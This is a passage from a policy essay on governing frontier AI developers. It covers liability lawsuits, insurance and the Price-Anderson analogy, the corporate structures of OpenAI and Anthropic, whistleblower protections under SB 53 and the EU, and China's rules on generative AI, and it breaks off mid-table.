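Proof is harder when a user harms somebody else. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A California case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate lawsuit over Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily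 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Cases where the victim isn't the user will matter most for severe risks, because the victims of an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack would also be harmed through somebody else's crime.

State governments have found a way around some of these obstacles. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state can usually win a consumer protection case by proving that the company misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. However, as with SB 53, a company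 can reduce its risk by promising less.

Harm spread thinly over many people is difficult to litigate, because few will sue over a small loss. Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected, solve part of this problem. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books it had downloaded, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. But copyright law sets damages per work, and the people owed money can be identified from a list of books. Nobody could draw up a similar list of the people harmed by the political polarisation that Mark's recommendation model caused.

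### When the developer cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed both the lawsuits and its high costs in court filings, and that it was losing $8–9 million a month.

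Character.ai is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally doesn't inherit old lawsuits, so anyone with an unpaid claim has to compete with other creditors for the proceeds, which are modest. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the winning bidder for the platform offered just over $32 million, and that Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sales was due on 7 and 8 December.

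Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Character.AI's founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Much of that money went to buying out investors, and later claimants can rarely recover money once it has left a company.

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it might cause. The problem is much worse for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets releases a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm:

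- The expected harm is 0.1% of $2 trillion, or $2 billion.
- The developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million.
- The remaining $1.95 billion of expected harm falls on everybody else.

A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth twenty times its price to society. A developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it, because it would save the developer only $50 million in expected liability payments. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the problem is the developer's limited assets, not the burden of proof. A company with $1 trillion in assets would expect to pay $1 billion, so it would buy the safeguard. But even a rich company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

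### Punitive damages for warning cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked something much worse, for which nobody could ever collect compensation. Punitive damages are payments on top of the victim's actual loss, usually for outrageous conduct. Here they would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well.

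Suppose the same release also has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm, perhaps by disabling a hospital for a few days. To raise the developer's expected payment by $1.95 billion, the court would have to award $1.95 billion divided by 5%, or $39 billion, which the developer could just about afford. The developer would now expect to pay roughly the full $2 billion, so the $100 million safeguard would be well worth buying if it also prevented the smaller accident.

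That condition matters because a developer might find a cheaper way to avoid the warning case. It could train its agents to stay away from hospitals without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warnings without doing much about the larger danger. He would therefore make damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, with high damages if the precautions that prevent the small accident would also make the catastrophe much less likely, and lower damages otherwise. This is the right principle, but a jury would find it very difficult to apply.

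The court would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. If the chance were 0.01%, the award would be $3.9 billion. If it were 1%, the award would be $390 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. An award of $39 billion for a $10 million harm would have a ratio of 3,900 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages in a case with $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At 9 to 1, the hospital case could bring at most $90 million in punitive damages. With a 5% chance of the accident, that adds $4.5 million to the developer's expected payment, or about 0.2% of the gap.

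The Supreme Court has sometimes been more flexible about punitive damages when the defendant's conduct could have done much more damage than it did. In 1993 it upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme might have cost its victim millions of dollars. However, it decided in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A statute setting out Weil's formula would at least give companies fair warning, which is one of the court's concerns, but it couldn't override the Constitution. Legislators might do better to create a large civil penalty, payable to the state, for taking the risk, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

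### Product liability in the European Union

European claimants will have less to prove. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so claimants won't have to argue that point as Garcia did. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they weren't careless.

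The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This rule is sensible because it is hard to prove what happened inside a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

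The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, with no cap on total compensation. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it to recover the cost of a break-in. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. AI developers will probably rely on it often, since new models regularly behave in ways their developers didn't expect.

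The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including some that product liability leaves out, such as claims by companies or victims of discrimination. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a developer's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claimants still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

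### How insurance could price and inspect risk

Most drivers have to carry insurance because many of them couldn't pay for a serious crash. Legislators could require the same of AI developers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's proposal in which the required coverage increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year that it will have to pay all of it. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the developer pays a premium of $50 million a year for this risk, even if nothing goes wrong. A safeguard that halves the risk lowers the premium to $25 million, so the developer saves money if the safeguard costs less than $25 million a year.

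An insurer also has a reason to inspect what it covers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring boilers in 1866, when they exploded regularly, and sent engineers to check the ones it covered. An AI insurer could similarly demand test results, interview staff and refuse to cover a model whose safeguards failed. If the law required insurance, a developer couldn't release a model that no insurer would cover. Insurance would then work much like a licence issued by a company that would lose money if the model caused harm.

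This gives insurers an advantage over the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. A lenient regulator keeps its fees unless the government catches it, whereas a lenient insurer pays more claims. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit. If there is a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe, an insurer that has sold a $10 billion policy expects to pay $10 million, or 0.5% of the expected harm. It would therefore make sense for the insurer to spend most of its effort on medium-sized accidents. It also has no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers do less to reduce risk than enthusiasts think, partly because they can protect themselves more cheaply by limiting what they cover.

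### The Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to pay up to another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million, the sum of the two.

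Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a shared fund. Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they run, wherever the accident happened. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators lose most of their usual legal defences, so victims don't need to prove negligence. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

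When nuclear operators share the cost of accidents, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant and grade it. A mutual insurer owned by the operators takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. AI developers could set up a similar system, and they have more expertise to inspect one another than any government does. But unlike most power companies, they compete directly, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers see an unreleased model.

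The cap is the act's main weakness. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including clean-up and decommissioning, at about 23 trillion yen, which was roughly $160 billion at the time of the estimate, or ten times the American fund. Above the cap, every operator is legally judgment-proof, even one that could pay more. Congress accepted this because it wanted nuclear power, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse a licence to an unsafe reactor. An AI law that copied the cap but not the licensing would limit developers' liability without including the main safeguard. If five developers each promised $10 billion, their fund would cover 2.5% of a $2 trillion catastrophe. It would be far more useful for accidents costing a few billion dollars, which could easily ruin a smaller company.

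### What insurers cover now

Many insurers have become less willing to cover AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses written by the insurance data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' and professionals' mistakes. A single flaw in a popular model might cause thousands of losses at once, which would be much harder for insurers to cope with than one large loss at one customer.

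Some specialist insurers do cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, much as Hartford did with boilers. These policies mostly cover businesses that use AI against ordinary errors.

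Frontier developers have found it harder to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.015% of a $2 trillion catastrophe. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay future claims.

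A law that required $10 billion of private cover today might therefore amount to a ban on frontier models. Governments could start with a smaller requirement and raise it as the market grew, or provide the rest of the cover themselves, as the United States did for nuclear reactors in 1957. Governments that provide cover should charge developers a premium based on risk, because free insurance would encourage the carelessness that liability is supposed to prevent.

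## Company charters, trusts and employees who speak out

A developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one. It might still be careful if the people in charge want it to be, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they did. But founders leave, change their minds or run short of money. Both companies therefore adopted unusual rules about who chooses the directors and what they must consider. The legal scholar Gad Weiss calls this "aligned structuring" in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. How long such rules last depends on who can enforce the company's purpose and who can change it.

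### Five ways to protect a purpose

A non-profit can control a for-profit company. The non-profit has no owners, so no shareholders can vote out its directors, who owe their duty to its charitable purpose. In the United States, the state's attorney general can go to court if the directors use charitable assets for something else. The directors can often amend the purpose, but assets the non-profit already holds remain bound to the original one. According to research Weiss cites, this supervision is often weak because attorneys general have few resources for it.

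The people a public benefit corporation affects can't enforce its public purpose. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh that purpose against profit. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. They will generally lose if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and made one that some sensible person could approve. If the directors propose dropping the public benefit, a simple majority of the voting shares can normally approve the change.

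A company can also issue a class of shares with special rights. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. A "golden share" lets its holder veto particular acts, such as a sale of the company. Holders of either kind enforce the company's purpose by voting, and the company generally can't remove their special rights without their consent.

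Trustees can hold a company's voting shares on behalf of a purpose instead of a person. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all of the company's voting shares to such a trust. Trustees can replace directors who neglect the purpose. But the trust's founding document determines who can sue the trustees or change the trust, and it need not give either power to anybody outside the company.

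Outsiders or workers can have seats on a company's board. German law requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Shareholders can't abolish those seats. If an AI company voluntarily created a seat for the public, whoever controlled its charter could usually remove it.

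### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive everything above that cap. A majority of the non-profit's directors held no shares in the business. All of them had a duty to the non-profit's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity.

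On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. No shareholder could overrule them, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board.

Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and some investors considered writing off their stakes. Many employees also had money at risk, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Five days after firing Altman, the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left.

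The directors had the legal power to hold out, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff while the same researchers continued their work at Microsoft, which had no comparable duty to humanity. Giving in may have been the better choice even for a director who cared only about the mission. A fuller explanation on the first day might have divided the employees and strengthened the board's position.

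### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. Investors wanted a more conventional structure, and a $6.6 billion funding round reportedly depended on OpenAI removing the profit caps within two years. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

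The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft about 27%. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock, apparently without profit caps. If OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, the Foundation will therefore get roughly a quarter of the gains instead of everything above the caps. It could receive more shares if the share price rises enough.

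The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, agreed not to object after negotiating changes. OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California. The most important conditions concern control and safety:

- The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
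- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to stay off that board.
- Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

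The condition on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a danger against profit. The safety committee can halt a release, much like a licensing authority inside the company. The main weakness is that the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect. A director who has approved a product for OpenAI Group is unlikely to object to it for the Foundation. The attorneys general also depend on OpenAI to tell them how it makes safety decisions.

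### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and profiting from it. He wanted up to $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm and the removal of both men. He also asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI argued that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary, had attached no conditions to his donations and wanted to hurt a competitor of xAI, the company he founded in 2023.

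In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026), the jury's decision indicated that Musk had noticed the alleged breaches more than three years before he sued. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

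The result leaves the attorneys general as the most credible enforcers of OpenAI's mission. A company usually drifts from its purpose through many small changes, so the deadline for other outsiders to sue can pass before they have good evidence that anything is wrong.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they worried about how OpenAI balanced safety and profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

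The trust holds special shares that are worth almost nothing but carry the right to elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. It also has some protective rights over actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office elect their successors, so investors can't replace a trustee they disagree with.

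Anthropic's trustees can elect directors who might delay a model, but they can't order a delay themselves. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from incompetent or eccentric trustees, but it could let shareholders override the trust in the kind of dispute it was meant for. Anthropic and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust in court, but the public can't. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could bargain over its structure as Jennings and Bonta did with OpenAI.

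The trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known promise, which was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company made that promise in 2023 in a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The policy had always let the board make changes after consulting the trustees, who had no veto.

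Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But the company had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it hurt the company. It would have been much more credible if an outside body had the power to refuse changes to it, as the Foundation's safety committee can refuse a release.

### What a public offering would change

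Anthropic's planned share sale would bring in thousands of new shareholders, but its co-founders' entity would keep 50.1% of the ordinary votes. If those votes also count when shareholders change the trust, outside investors could not form the supermajority needed to change it without the founders. The founders could still weaken the trust if enough investors joined them.

Going public also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over a company's public benefit. OpenAI is moving toward a public offering as well, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* gives its value as $852 billion. At that value, shareholders would need a combined stake of about $17 billion to sue while the company is private, but only $2 million after a listing. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could easily afford that, though either would probably lose because courts defer heavily to directors. Shareholders would have a better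 chance if they could prove that the company had misled investors about its safety practices.

The effect of a stock market listing on investor pressure is less clear. A listed company can raise money from many people, so no single investor can threaten to cut off its funding. But its directors and employees see a share price every day and have no equally visible measure of benefit to humanity.

### Weiss's case against relying on structure

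Weiss is sceptical that regulators should encourage or require structures like these, mainly because formal votes are only one kind of power. An investor can refuse the next round of funding, a cloud company can withhold computing power, and a star founder can leave and take the staff along.

Suppose a product would bring society a net benefit of 5 units, or 15 with an extra safety feature. The trustee who controls the company cares only about society, but an investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately. If the company fails, society gets nothing. The trustee therefore releases the product without the feature, and society loses the 10 units the feature would have added. A trustee who never compromised could resist the investor, but would also destroy products that do more good than harm.

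Outside directors with good intentions can still judge badly, because founders who have spent years on a technology know far more about it than someone who attends board meetings. If a danger is hard to recognise without technical knowledge, an honest outsider may miss it, or may block a safe product because the founders' reassurances sound self-interested. Outsiders are more useful when the technology is easy to understand but its effects on society are not, as in Weiss's example of a music recommendation system that might narrow people's cultural tastes.

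Weiss also doubts that profit caps make investors more careful. Many investors in AI are technology companies that want early access to models or more customers for their cloud services, and a cap on financial returns doesn't affect those aims. In 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups.

A cap can even make an investor oppose safety spending. Suppose an investor owns half of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost.

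| Cap on the investor's payout | Without the feature | If it pays off | If it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $2.5 million loss |
| $500 million | $50 million | $60 million | $45 million | $2.5 million gain |

The feature is good for society and, on average, for the company. But an investor with a $50 million cap can only lose from it, while one with a $500 million cap has the same incentives as an investor with no cap.

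Weiss thinks the legal form of a public benefit corporation adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already justify safety spending as good for long-term profits, and courts rarely second-guess them. Unusual structures also make it harder to raise money and hire people. Anthropic could adopt one despite this because investors were eager. It raised $580 million in its second main funding round, compared with a median of $23 million for start-ups at that stage.

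### How well the analysis fits

The crisis at OpenAI fits Weiss's account of informal power very closely. Anthropic's abandoned promise fits too, although no investor is known to have demanded the change. If Anthropic's leaders believed that falling behind would be worse for society than continuing, they were in the position of Weiss's trustee, except that the pressure came from competitors instead of an investor. But a company tempted by profit would give the same explanation, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell which motive led to the decision.

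The evidence on profit caps is more mixed. As Weiss acknowledges, OpenAI's restructuring suggests that its caps mattered, although critics had called the cap of 100 times the original investment too high to do so. Investors would hardly have pressed the company to remove caps that had no effect.

Weiss also underrates one advantage of a formal structure. Because OpenAI had started as a charity, two attorneys general could demand concessions when it wanted to restructure. If it had always been an ordinary corporation, they would have had no comparable power to insist on a safety committee that can stop a release. The non-profit's control failed when the directors tried to use it in a hurry, but that control proved fairly hard to remove.

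### More democratic companies

Weiss asks whether disinterested outsiders can control an AI company. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes involving many more people. Employees could have seats on the board, shares with extra votes or committees with a say in management decisions. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could advise the board, hold a seat on it or make binding decisions on contentious questions. Juries of specialists could score how serious a model's harmful effects are when the company's staff can't agree on what is acceptable.

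The proposals also use purpose trusts and golden shares to better protect a company's values, and cooperatives to own shared infrastructure. Visa began as a cooperative of banks that did not want a competitor to own the payment network they all used, and newspapers founded the Associated Press in a similar way. AI developers or their customers could likewise own a shared testing laboratory.

The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees may not act in the public interest when they have a lot of money at stake. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are good evidence for this concern. The board, which was appointed to protect the company's mission, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's staff had more influence that week than any works council, and they used it to get him reinstated. They may have been right about Altman, but they were hardly neutral. Volkswagen cheated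 on diesel emissions tests while its workers held half the seats on its supervisory board.

A council of outsiders with no shares would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would face Weiss's objections about knowledge and informal power. A golden share looks more promising because its holder needs to judge only a few major decisions. If an independent body had held one at Anthropic, with a veto over changes to the pause commitment, the company would have had to persuade that body that the change was justified.

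### Which employees the law protects

Directors, trustees and regulators can act only on what they know, and employees often know about a danger first. California's SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities that a developer has broken the law, including by violating its own safety framework. It also protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report some dangers that break no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the restriction to these employees applies only to reports about lawful dangers, although the San Francisco Public Press describes the law as protecting only people in critical safety roles.

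Suppose an engineer in the advertising department discovers that the company skipped a safety test its framework requires. SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General. If the framework never required the test, she probably has no protection, however dangerous the model is. The law would protect a colleague on the safety team, but only if the colleague had reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. Nobody can reliably estimate whether a new model's dangers reach the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so a cautious employee might well stay quiet.

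Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, protected employees can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board. Reports from safety staff are exempt from public records requests. Luskin (2025) praises the law for creating a secure channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

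The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, even though developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An early draft covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed it in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies were worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. Those worries are a reason to restrict what people can tell journalists, but a weak reason to deny protection to contractors who report confidentially to the state.

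An employer that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can win damages and ask a judge to stop the retaliation.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers many contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring that dozens of people be at risk.

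The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants, former employees, shareholders and directors. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which matters because couples in the AI industry often work for the same few companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

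The EU generally protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of EU law, not merely something dangerous. However, the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so leaving a serious danger unaddressed may itself be a violation. The larger gap in protection is that most frontier developers employ their researchers mainly in the United States, where a European court would struggle to get a fired whistleblower's job back.

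### Secrecy agreements and shares

Legal protection doesn't help employees much if they could lose a lot of money by speaking out. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the US Senate that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. After journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements.

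Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop safety staff from making protected reports. But the Public Press points out that the law doesn't specifically address companies that take back equity. Until a company goes public, it can also decide who may take part in a share sale, so it can hurt a critic financially by excluding them, even if it lets them keep their equity.

Suppose a researcher has $5 million of shares and thinks that reporting a danger brings a 20% chance of losing them. Her expected loss is $1 million, before counting the risk to her career. If she prevents an accident, the benefit goes to everybody else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission addresses this problem by paying whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those percentages, SB 53's maximum fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000, so rewards alone wouldn't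 persuade her. Banning companies from taking back whistleblowers' shares or excluding whistleblowers from share sales would address the problem more directly.

Shares also discourage disclosure even when the employer does nothing wrong. If bad news lowers the value of the company, the person who reports it makes colleagues who hold shares poorer. A public offering would help a little, because employees could sell vested shares on the open market, but they would still have to stay for the rest to vest.

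### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

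The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three described their concerns in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

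Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even to a reputable organisation. But OpenAI's remaining employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and that one of the three says the dispute concerned an outside evaluator. Whatever OpenAI intended, some employees will probably tell the next evaluator less. The Foundation's safety committee could reduce the damage by examining the evidence and publishing its conclusions.

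SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is accurate. METR is a private non-profit, not a government authority, so the law does not clearly protect conversations with it. This is a serious gap if states are going to rely on outside auditors, who learn a lot from candid conversations with staff. Any law that requires audits should protect employees who answer the auditor's questions.

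### Professional licences and oaths

Some people have proposed giving AI researchers duties to the public like those of doctors and engineers. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. An oath may influence those who take it seriously, but an employer can replace anyone who refuses an order with someone who hasn't taken the oath.

American engineers who design public buildings have a stronger position. A licensed engineer must approve the plans, and the professional code requires engineers to put public safety first. If an engineer refuses to sign a dangerous design, the employer must find another licensed engineer, who would also risk losing their licence by signing it. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

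Many doctors take an oath, but their duties are enforceable because they need a licence to practise. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council removed Andrew Wakefield from the medical register for dishonest and unethical conduct in the research he used to link a vaccine to autism. He could no longer practise medicine in Britain, even if an employer wanted to hire him.

Such duties are enforceable because the law reserves certain work for licensed people, the profession has standards for doing it, and an independent board can bar people from practising. AI research has none of these. Most American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence either, and software engineers have shown little interest in getting one. The national body that sets engineering exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

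A law could bar frontier developers from releasing a model or using it internally until a licensed safety officer signs the risk assessment. The officer would also have a legal duty to report serious dangers to the state. Licensing every AI researcher would be excessive, since most of them never decide whether a model is safe to release.

The company would still choose and pay its officer, and could look for a lenient one. A board would struggle to discipline somebody for poor judgement while experts disagree about what counts as adequate safety evidence. The board could start with clearer offences, such as signing an assessment without reading the test results or hiding a failed test. An officer who refused to do either could tell the chief executive that any licensed replacement would have to refuse as well.

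## Laws that prescribe what values a model may have

A licensed safety officer could stop a dangerous release, but the developer would still decide what its model treats as right and wrong. A government can take over that decision. China requires every public chatbot to follow official values, while the US government sets conditions for the models it buys. A third approach, which is still mostly a proposal, would make models obey the laws that already apply to people.

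### China's rules on generative AI

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI services offered to the public. Providers must "uphold the core socialist values", twelve ideals that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, harmony, equality and democracy. Their models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The rules also ban discrimination, obscenity and the promotion of terrorism, which many other governments restrict too.

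Nobody can measure harmony, so officials turned the values into test scores. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess it and file the results with the regulator before launch. A technical standard from February 2024 listed 31 risks and set minimum results, and a similar national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version included these tests:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
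|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
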